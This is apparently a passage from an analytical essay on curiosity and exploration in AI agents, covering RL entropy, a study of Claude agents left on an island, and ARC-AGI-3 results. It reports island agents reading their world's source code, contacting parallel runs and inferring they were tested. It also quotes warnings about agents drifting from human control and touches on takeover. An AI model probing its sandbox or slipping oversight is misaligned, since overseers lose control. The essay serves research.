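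*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that stopped exploring during training. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. This can limit later learning, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves few alternatives for training to strengthen. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that the remaining entropy also limits the size of the training updates.

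Preserving variety often improves results. In preliminary experiments for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a stronger reward for entropy prevented the collapse more effectively and improved test results. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports substantial gains from an entropy term, including when the model gets many attempts at each problem. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how bonuses for rare or diverse answers reduced the collapse and increased accuracy.

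But entropy is only a rough guide to progress. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two depends heavily on the task. Too much entropy is also harmful, because the noise obscures the reward signal. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that one common remedy prevents entropy collapse but performance still stalls later, which suggests that a lack of variety is not the whole problem.

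Some researchers have tried curiosity rewards in the older sense. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model more for answers that it considered unlikely. Without a limit, this could teach the model to write strange but wrong answers, so the method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead uses the model's internal activity to measure how different an answer is from others, because methods such as random network distillation need extra networks that complicate training at this scale.

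### Curiosity from a model's own predictions

Learning progress avoids the noisy-TV problem, but calculating it takes a lot of computation, because the agent's model has to learn from each observation before its improvement can be measured. Language models and similar systems may reduce this computation, because they can learn from examples in their input without any change to their connections. Researchers call this in-context learning.

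*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such a model could supply the curiosity reward for training another agent. The method measures how much the model learns from an observation by comparing how well it predicts later observations with and without seeing that observation.

They proved that no reward of this general type can measure information gain without bias in every environment, because an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the model anything about how the world works. For example, seeing which room you are in helps you predict what you will see next, even if you already know the building's layout. When each experiment's result depends on the action and the hidden rules, but not on the state left by the last action, the bias disappears and their reward approaches the true information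 gain as the series of experiments gets longer.

The researchers tested this on three tasks: mapping an unknown function, breaking codes in the game Mastermind and discovering the rules of a simulated alchemy set. In Mastermind without noise, surprisal worked about as well as the new reward. They then added an "evil" colour that the game replaced with a random one before giving feedback. Agents trained on surprisal did worse than agents that guessed at random, while those trained on the new reward still did well.

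In the function-mapping task, agents rewarded only for how well the function could be predicted at the end explored as well as the curious ones. So an agent can learn to explore without a separate curiosity reward if its task depends on the information and training rewards the result. However, the tasks were small, and the predictors were trained specially for them. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models often make poorly calibrated predictions, which would distort the reward.

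### Can the drive fade?

In an online discussion, Byrnes called a curiosity drive "probably essential during early RL training", but thought an AI that can reason about its own thinking could plausibly do without it. He points out that people already gather information without curiosity, as when they read a boring book because they expect it to help with something they want. He also wants the drive off for safety. If his house is on fire, he doesn't want the AI to be torn between saving him and finding out how people behave when they are burning.

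His correspondent objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might fail to update its decisions. It might overlook a fire hose or not notice that the floor was getting hot.

Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need an innate drive to protect its queen, even though the queen is so important. The program can learn from experience, or work out from the likely consequences, that losing the queen is usually bad, and DeepMind's AlphaZero plays very well without such a drive. Similarly, if people can see that an AI isn't updating its decisions enough, a sufficiently smart and self-aware AI can see it too and correct the problem. The correspondent found this helpful but still thought that researchers would have to understand how curiosity works to build such an AI.

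The comparison works well against the idea that every useful behaviour needs its own drive, since AlphaZero didn't need one to protect its queen. It works less well for curiosity. A chess program that loses its queen usually loses the game and can learn from that during training, but an agent that never opens a door may never find out what was behind it. AlphaZero's designers also built in help with exploring. Its search gives extra weight to moves it has rarely examined, and its training adds random noise to the choice of moves.

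A smart agent with a good record of past surprises could still notice some of what it was missing. Byrnes's reply is therefore strongest for an AI that already knows a lot about how discoveries happen, which is the kind he had in mind.

The experiments support a weaker version of his claim about early training. Agents that start from nothing often fail when rewards are sparse, and a curiosity reward can rescue them. But Go-Explore did better with an archive and random actions, DreamerV3 used milestones, and language models begin with human text. Early learners need some source of useful experience, and curiosity is only one of the possible sources. (It may be harder to replace in the brain-like AI that Byrnes studies, which might have to learn much more for itself.)

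There is less evidence about whether an agent can safely lose its curiosity drive. Agent57 shifted to less curious strategies on some games, but its controller did this by comparing scores, without the agent reasoning about its own thinking. It was also still playing the game it had trained on. A proper test would train an agent with a curiosity reward, remove the reward, and then give the agent an unfamiliar problem where it had to decide what was worth investigating.

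If a model's attempts lose variety early in training (entropy collapse), it may have less to learn from later, even if it can reason well about how to explore within a single attempt. The loss happens through updates between attempts, which developers usually control, so they could keep a bonus for variety until training ends and leave it out of the deployed system.

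## What do AI agents do when nobody gives them a task?

If a finished agent has no curiosity rewards, it isn't obvious what would make it explore. It might just wait for instructions. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested this by leaving coding agents on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task.

### Thirty hours on an island

The MIT team ran thirteen copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, on the model Claude Opus 4.7. Each copy was alone on an island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, including a tall column named the Spire. An agent could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It read the position of everything as text, and nothing on the island gave it a score.

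Every hour, the software restored the island to its starting state and cleared each agent's conversation. The agents kept only their files, which included a log of events and notes on what they had learned. Whenever an agent stopped, it got an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." This made it hard for the agents to stop, though they could choose what to do.

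The agents built towers, climbed the platforms, drew pictures with the cubes and played versions of basketball and bowling. One hopped around a circle of eight cubes, following its own rule not to touch the ground. Another lost its ring in the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. A third recorded fifty rounds of two-block juggling in 2.4 seconds, then noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to land. It had been grabbing the blocks again before they flew anywhere, so it cancelled the record and did ten real rounds.

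In early runs, before the researchers sealed them off, agents explored beyond the island. They read the source code that defined their world or came across parallel runs and interacted with them. Some inferred from the folder structure that they were in an experiment and began taking notes on what the researchers were testing.

Some agents also spent time doing nothing. In hour 17, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the edge of a spiral galaxy it had made from cubes, and then answered a series of automatic messages with just a full stop each time. Cloos and colleagues found that without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. The resets therefore did part of what boredom is supposed to do.

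Other agents stayed busy but kept to one kind of activity. From hour 15 to hour 30, agent 9 mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one each hour, including a sundial, an octagon and several constellations. Agent 12 made a new ground figure every hour from hour 2 to the end. At the start of a session, it would check its list of past figures and pick one that wasn't on it. This method is much like using the archive in novelty search, and it has the same weakness, since an agent that can already make a butterfly probably learns little by making a sailboat.

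These agents had no goal, so it is hard to say whether they were stuck. The hourly reset also made long projects pointless, because it soon erased anything an agent built.

### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave the thirteen experienced agents four assigned goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with thirteen new agents that used the same model but had empty notes.

| Goal | Experienced agents | New agents |
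|---|---|---|
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 succeeded | 2 of 13 succeeded |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The network hadn't changed, so the agents' notes must account for the difference. To check this, the researchers deleted single pieces of knowledge from the notes. One was that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When they removed every mention of this from agent 2's files, the agent went from six towers to two on average, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same.

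Six agents found a technique the designers didn't know about. A block thrown straight up from the ground can't reach the top of the Spire, but one thrown while the agent is rising in a jump can, because the block keeps some of the agent's speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had added this rule without being asked when it wrote the island's code.

Agent 1 found the rule by investigating an unexpected result. It expected a block thrown in mid-jump to rise to about 26 units, but the block reached 32. It guessed that the block was inheriting the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should peak lower than one thrown from a standstill, even though it starts higher. The block thrown on the way down reached 16.27, compared with 19.55 for the standing throw. Agent 1 wrote the rule in its notes, and an hour later it tried different timings and got a block to almost 44. When the researchers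 deleted the technique from its files, the time it took to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

An agent's notes could also hurt its performance. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was one of the weakest tower builders until the researchers deleted the belief. Agent 12 had marked as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and had warned its future self that trying to climb was futile. It never got onto a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the tests, although the other twelve agents had all recorded how to do so.

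Agent 12 did plenty of different things but still missed half of what the island offered. Finding something new to draw each hour didn't make it go back and question an old note. A rule to retest important beliefs from time to time would have helped more, and so would reading another agent's notes, a remedy Cloos and colleagues suggest.

The best evidence for curiosity comes from one of the new agents. The researchers had asked it to build as many five-block towers as possible. It had twelve cubes, enough for two towers, so it built two and announced that it had reached the maximum. It then tried things it hadn't done yet, such as climbing a plateau to fetch the rock, and noticed a cube that hadn't been there before. It threw the rock on purpose, got more cubes, and finished with five towers. An agent that stopped when the job looked complete would have missed this. However, the agent had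 plenty of time left and nothing else to do, so even a small chance of learning something useful would have justified exploring.

The tests show that thirty hours of free exploration are better preparation than none. No group of agents spent that time on deliberate practice or systematic testing instead, so the tests don't show whether play is better than either.

### Did the prompt make them curious?

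The thirteen agents had a file describing their character, which included the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The study might therefore show only that agents act bored when they are told they get bored easily.

Cloos and colleagues checked this with five more agents that had no such file and a much shorter system prompt, keeping everything else the same. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The description doesn't seem necessary for that range, but five agents is a small sample, and the comparison used a fixed list of activities that could miss subtler changes. These agents still got the empty memory files, with their instructions to record techniques and test uncertain beliefs. The learning tests used only agents with the description, so we don't know whether the other five learned as much.

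The description wasn't sufficient either. Five agents running on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, received it in full but did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. An AI judge counted about 38 episodes of play per run for Claude, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5.

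The model, or the coding assistant built around it, thus seems to matter more than the description. A model can evidently be good at difficult work and still do little when it has no task. GPT-5.5 could write the code for the island, but it was the least playful of the three models when placed there. Within the Claude family, playfulness might increase with ability, since Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each measure of play.

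*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, varied the instructions more systematically. Twenty agents, running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, started on a grid where they had to find food to survive. They could reproduce, and they could leave written notes for one another. No agent lived longer than 100 time steps, and each run lasted until the population died out or reached 3,000 steps. The researchers changed the last part of the prompt and ran each version five times:

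| What the prompt added to the rules | Average survival of the population | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| The agent has no set goal and may explore, cooperate, compete or do anything else | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| The agent has a desire to create and innovate | 108 steps | 9.6 |

Agents without encouragement wrote fewer than half as many notes as those in the second group, but their populations survived almost as long. Survival is the better measure of competence here because most notes in the study contained nothing new. The agents with a desire to create wrote the most but soon died out because they neglected food and reproduction, even though their prompt had asked them to balance creativity with survival.

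The agents in the first group still had human-like dispositions, though, because they were randomly assigned personality traits, including one that ran from "routine-oriented" to "novelty-seeking". No group lacked both the personality traits and the encouragement to explore. A separate group had no personality traits but did get the encouragement, and its notes were about as complex as the second group's.

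An instruction to be curious did little to help a much weaker model. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent built on the small model Qwen3-4B to invent its own tasks and save notes between runs. It looked at the files around it only when the prompt encouraged exploring, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking perfect squares, all exercises that are common in training data.

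The agent also set itself the same task repeatedly because it had not recorded doing it. Its tasks varied most when it saved each one with its actions and their results. This is informal evidence from one small model, but it fits the view that such repetition comes from poor memory rather than a lack of boredom. Nachkov and colleagues expect that training could teach agents to choose better tasks, since the model had probably never practiced this.

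### Sampling or investigating?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents aren't curious. They point out that a language model's connections are fixed once training ends, so the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next word. Developers can get more varied output by adding randomness, or by generating many answers and keeping the best, but this only draws more samples from the same model and doesn't improve the agent's understanding of what it is working on.

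They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended work:

1. The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and not just what it will itself write.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have dropped out of the text the model can see at once.
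5. In open-ended work, the agent also decides for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples thinks up many hypotheses, tests them in an arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious one works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that would best tell them apart. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and both predict that the material melts below 900 degrees. Measuring the melting point won't help the agent choose between them. But if only one predicts that the material conducts electricity, a single conductivity test could distinguish them.

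Amayuelas and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that in-context learning already improves a model's predictions as observations come in. They accept that this can meet the first two conditions, but reply that it doesn't by itself make the agent seek out informative observations, and that the improvement is lost once the text that produced it is gone. The second is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that an agent can run commands and read the results without getting better at predicting them. The third is that reinforcement learning does change a model's connections. They reply that it usually does so between tasks, too late to affect what the agent investigates during a task.

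Agent 1's work on the island looks a lot like what they ask for. It predicted a height, noticed that the prediction was wrong, chose a throw that could have refuted its explanation, and kept the rule in its notes through the hourly resets. It also chose the question itself. But Cloos and colleagues selected this episode as an illustration, so it doesn't show how agents usually behave.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes behavioural tests for agents whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The island study ran tests similar to two of these. Experienced agents did better than new ones, and they kept this advantage after a reset but lost it when the relevant notes were deleted. However, the study scored the agents' success at tasks, whereas the proposed tests score their predictions. Nobody tested whether the agents prefer informative actions when other actions would be just as useful.

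Amayuelas and colleagues say that until somebody runs such tests, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in these agents, not that the agents lack it. Their central claim, that current agents explore only by chance, is stronger. It is better supported for the systems they examine in detail, whose designs are open to inspection, than for current agents in general.

An agent that explores for purely practical reasons would also fail one of their tests, even if it investigated very well. To pass, an agent has to prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions, and lose that preference when researchers switch off its curiosity signal. An agent that calculates the value of information might show the preference, but it would have no separate signal to switch off.

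### Discovery without curiosity

An agent can make discoveries without meeting the conditions, and Amayuelas and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist, which automates research, have made "outstanding progress", although people supply the problem and the measure of success in both. They also discuss Voyager, a Minecraft agent that builds up a library of reusable skills even though nothing in it checks its predictions about the game.

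Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, similarly distinguish what an agent produces from how it produces it. They think that agents already produce results that are new, valuable and surprising, and give the example of GPT-5.2 deriving a new formula in theoretical physics. They also think that agents lack intrinsic motivation, meaning an interest in the task for its own sake. If both claims are right, intrinsic motivation isn't necessary for at least some discoveries. They cite research suggesting that it makes people more creative, but this may not apply to AI agents.

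These examples don't show an AI choosing its own problems, and people chose AlphaEvolve's. An AI acting against human wishes couldn't rely on anyone to choose its problems, but if it already had a goal, it could choose them by looking for obstacles to that goal.

### Does a borrowed disposition count as human-like?

Much of what the island agents did was obviously human, such as drawing hearts and constellations, playing sports and building monuments. Presumably they learned from human writing what people do with free time, just as Nachkov and colleagues' agent had learned what beginners do with a programming language. The agents without the character file did much the same things, so this tendency probably comes mostly from training. If so, a developer can't remove it by deleting a line from the prompt, and language-model agents are poor examples of the AI Taylor had in mind, one that resembles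 a human but never gets bored.

It is still unclear whether the behaviour involves any feeling. Cloos and colleagues claim only that it has the outward features of play. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider the curiosity that developers produce with rewards a synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. They think authentic intrinsic motivation involves finding a task interesting in itself and experiencing the choice to do it as one's own. They also warn that an agent that did what it enjoyed could gradually stop doing what people asked, and that people could perhaps lose control of it.

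The agents also behaved differently from easily bored people, who tend to leave dull situations. Although their prompt described them as easily bored, the agents could keep answering messages with just a full stop.

We can't tell from the island whether the agents had a drive to explore, because exploring never conflicted with another goal. In *TerraLingua*, by contrast, the agents with a desire to create made things while their food ran out. One could say that creating was simply the goal the researchers had given them, but it worked like a harmful drive. The desire was only a paragraph of text, which a developer, or an AI writing prompts for its own copies, could add while there was something to explore and delete afterwards.

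## Do AI agents stall on long, unfamiliar tasks, and for want of what?

The agents on the island had nothing to achieve, so they couldn't really fail. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. It is a better test of stalling because each game can be won, but players aren't told how. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the set.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

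An AI's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed on a first attempt and a is the number the AI needed. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 scores 25%, and one that took 100 scores 1%. An AI can earn a little extra for beating the human. Later levels count for more, so in a six-level game the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. An agent that played three levels at human speed and then got stuck would score 6/21, or about 29%. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so it can't win by trying everything.

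In March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the tutorial level of six-level games, at human speed, would have scored 4.8%.

The prompt for every official *ARC-AGI-3* run includes the words "Your goal is to win." The model therefore has a goal from the start, and its difficulty is finding out what counts as winning. This makes the benchmark less a test of drives than the paper's description suggests, which is that a player must decide what to aim for "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues".

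### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% and failed in different ways.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory too soon. It finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, even though it wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets. In another game, it had found by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern on the screen.

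GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on one interpretation of a game. In a game about reflections, it identified the mirror effect, but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi. It never kept to the reflection idea long enough to make a plan.

Only Opus's behaviour looks like a lack of boredom. An urge to try something else might have led it to drop its theory, though it would still have needed a better one. The same urge would probably have made GPT-5.5 worse, since it already dropped good ideas too easily. Both models might have done better by checking their ideas against what had happened so far, which would have given Opus a reason to abandon its theory and GPT-5.5 a reason to keep the right one.

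### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the other two November scores in reviews of the models.

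Memory explains part of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its developers because the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

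When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with summaries, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The foundation says humans can solve all of them, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

Before the change, Sol dwelt on each action and made little progress, but the same model improved once it could retain its own reasoning. An observer could easily have attributed the earlier behavior to a lack of boredom or curiosity. Boredom would have been a poor substitute for memory, because an agent can't tire of earlier attempts it has forgotten.

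GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that lost reasoning was a large part of the problem. Under the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at a low level of reasoning but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, perhaps because the software then had less to discard. When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level.

Memory can't explain everything, because Astra scored eight times as much as Sol under the standard set-up. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, listing objects, rules and planned moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won, but now thinks that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands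 a game's rules. Astra's training may still have rewarded exploring.

Scaffolds have also raised scores without any change to the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Two Claude models together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which inflates the scores a little. Strands Agents, which makes its own scaffold, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

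A program that has to match the record seems like a good remedy for Opus 4.7's problem, because a false theory soon leads to a wrong prediction. But success on public games may not carry over to new ones. In the foundation's early tests, a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's scores are stronger evidence because they come from games the foundation keeps private.

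### A search program that got stuck

Much simpler programs can also make progress. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built an agent for a six-game preview of the benchmark. It had no language model, no training and no curiosity reward. It worked like this:

1. The program divides the screen into blocks of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons.
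2. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and where each action led.
3. If the current screen has a promising action that it hasn't tried, it takes that action.
4. If not, it follows the shortest known route to a screen that does.
5. When it runs out of promising actions, it moves on to less promising ones.

With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 levels and random play solved nine. On the three private games, the program solved ten levels, random play solved six, and an agent that used GPT-4.1 to write code solved five. In a full eight-hour run, the program typically solved 30 of the 52 levels.

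The map seems to have mattered more than the preference for untried actions. Rudakov and colleagues also tested a version that favoured untried actions on the current screen but couldn't plan a route to untried actions elsewhere. On one game, it did slightly worse than a version without that preference.

The full program arguably has a drive towards novelty, since it heads for untried actions whether or not they seem likely to win the game. That drive contributed to a loop in the official competition. Because of a bug, the program didn't record an action as tried if the action reset the game. Whenever such an action was the nearest "untried" one, the program repeatedly went to it and reset the game. It solved 12 private levels in the official run, compared with a median of 16 in the researchers' own runs. A stronger drive towards novelty wouldn't have helped, because the program lacked an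 accurate record of what it had tried.

The approach works poorly when a game has too many possible screens, and it would fail if the same action could have different results. It often needs far more actions than a person does, which the benchmark's current scoring penalizes heavily.

Later agents handled dead ends in different ways. According to ARC Prize, the runner-up in a competition stage that ended in June 2026 ignored a type of object for the rest of a level if clicking it never changed anything. This rule is boredom in the functional sense, though it only checks past clicks. ARC Prize describes no such rule for the winner, a small language model that played by writing Python code. The winner's makers found that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse.

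That winner also makes it less clear that agents stall for lack of memory, because its scaffold kept deleting the oldest messages. But the model could store information about the game in Python variables, which may have made up for the loss.

By December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for a system with "no learned exploration policy". The system's agents test their ideas with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. An agent can use the list of rejected hypotheses to see which ideas to avoid, so it doesn't have to get bored with them first. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so these files are only part of the explanation.

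### Can one button win the games?

These scores would be weak evidence about exploration if an agent could win by pressing buttons blindly. In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) concludes that trivial strategies can win all 25 public games. Ten supposedly take a single blind action, and several others take 50 to 200 repetitions of one action.

Many of these wins are probably software errors. Liew found that a click without coordinates crashes the game engine, and that the software then reports a win in 18 of the 25 games. Liew's separation of these crashes from the results of the study's own agent looks doubtful. Every game has at least six levels, so one legitimate action could not finish a game, yet the agent's most reliable win took one action and came just after the software logged an error. Also, 200 random actions per game won none of the 25 games, which would be unlikely if ten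 of them could really be won with one blind action.

The wins by repetition are harder to explain. They also seem inconsistent with the foundation's own checks, which required each level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten after a million random actions. Liew accepts that the private games are still a genuine test, so the criticism weakens results on public games more than it weakens Astra's.

One of Liew's agents did stall, because it wasn't allowed to explore and its planning prompt required a hypothesis before it would act. It had no hypothesis, so it took no actions. Letting it plan from the first screen would have got it to act without any change to its motives.

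### How people explore the same games

If people win these games by following their curiosity, their exploration should look different from an AI's. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played the public games. They compared 144 successful attempts by 64 people with successful attempts by AI agents with scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the purpose of each stretch of play, and a researcher checked 30 of the classifications and agreed with all of them.

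| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken at least partly to gain information | 37.5% | 42.4% |
| Of these, exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Of these, testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Of these, investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Of these, a combination | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Average actions from first triggering a rule to recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| Wrong beliefs about rules later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
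| Failed attempts followed by recovery | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |

Exploring without a hypothesis is the closest thing here to idle curiosity. For example, one player didn't know what some new purple objects were, by their own account, so they clicked on them and tried jumping another piece across them. About 15% of people's actions were exploring of this kind, compared with about 5% of the agents'. The real gap may be smaller, because some of the agents' combined actions probably included it too.

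The agents sought information about as often as people did and recognised the rules sooner. So an agent doesn't need much aimless exploring to win these games. However, the comparison includes only successful attempts, so it can't show whether such exploring helps. People were also told that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, so they had little reason to save actions.

The games may also favour players who start with a hypothesis, because the effects of an action are usually visible at once. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include hidden states, delayed effects and rules that defy common sense. First guesses would then be wrong more often, and trying things to see what happens might be more useful.

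Human drives did not keep people from giving up either. In the foundation's own tests, players had at least 20 minutes per game, but unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes. Successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes. The researchers excluded a few testers who rushed through the games and often abandoned hard ones for easier ones, because they believed these testers had misunderstood the $5 bonus for each win.

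### Exploration or a drive to explore?

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that exploration matters, since a player can't discover most of the rules any other way. But it provides very little evidence about drives, because none of these studies varied an agent's curiosity while keeping everything else the same. We also don't know that Astra lacks curiosity, since it may have picked up something similar from human writing, as the island agents seem to have.

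A better test would run a model that stalls in four ways: unchanged, with a better memory, with an instruction to drop any approach it has stopped learning from, and with both. OpenAI's experiment with Sol covers the first two. Even if the instruction ended stalls that a better memory didn't, the model might be following it only to win.

### Work that takes hours or days

ARC Prize says that its games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Their rules and goals are fixed, and most take a person only a few minutes. AI agents do worse on longer tasks, though they are improving quickly.

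In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete its research tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

A completion rate doesn't show whether the failed runs looped, quit or got the work wrong. But the contrast doesn't suggest that the agents' main problem was a lack of boredom. Watching a training run is presumably one of the duller jobs, and an agent that craved variety might do it worse. Writing the code seems more likely to expose gaps in skill.

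*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test, run outside OpenAI, of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two in the title, met its standard for an employee, so a near-perfect score on unfamiliar games doesn't make a model a reliable worker.

Choosing what to try next is a more direct test of exploration. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which separated the model's judgement from its programming. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

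This is a problem about the value of information, because each experiment uses up computing power that could have gone to another. Opus 5.5 evidently had good judgement about which experiments to run. Its efficiency doesn't settle whether it also had anything like curiosity. People had also chosen the eight problems.

When many agents work on a problem, it matters less if one gets stuck. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

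Suppose each agent has only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the right approach and otherwise achieves nothing. If their chances are independent, 10,000 agents will almost certainly include one that succeeds, because the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This works even if no agent ever gives up on a bad approach. A person or program only has to recognise the success, which a computer can do for a formal proof.

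Copies of one model aren't independent, though. If they share a mistaken assumption, adding more copies won't correct it, and the scaffold may have to assign them different approaches. A good lead from outside can also greatly reduce how much they have to explore. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still achieved a great deal, but people had already found where to search.

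## Would a takeover need open-ended discovery?

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem were working towards a specific goal. Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search with Joel Lehman, thinks aiming at such an ambitious goal is usually a poor way to reach it. In 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, about what this means for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Stanley expects a superintelligence to explore whatever interests it rather than organise itself around a goal.

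If he is right, a superintelligence is unlikely to work step by step towards power. But his argument is about goals that require unforeseeable discoveries, and a takeover might not require many.

### Stanley's argument

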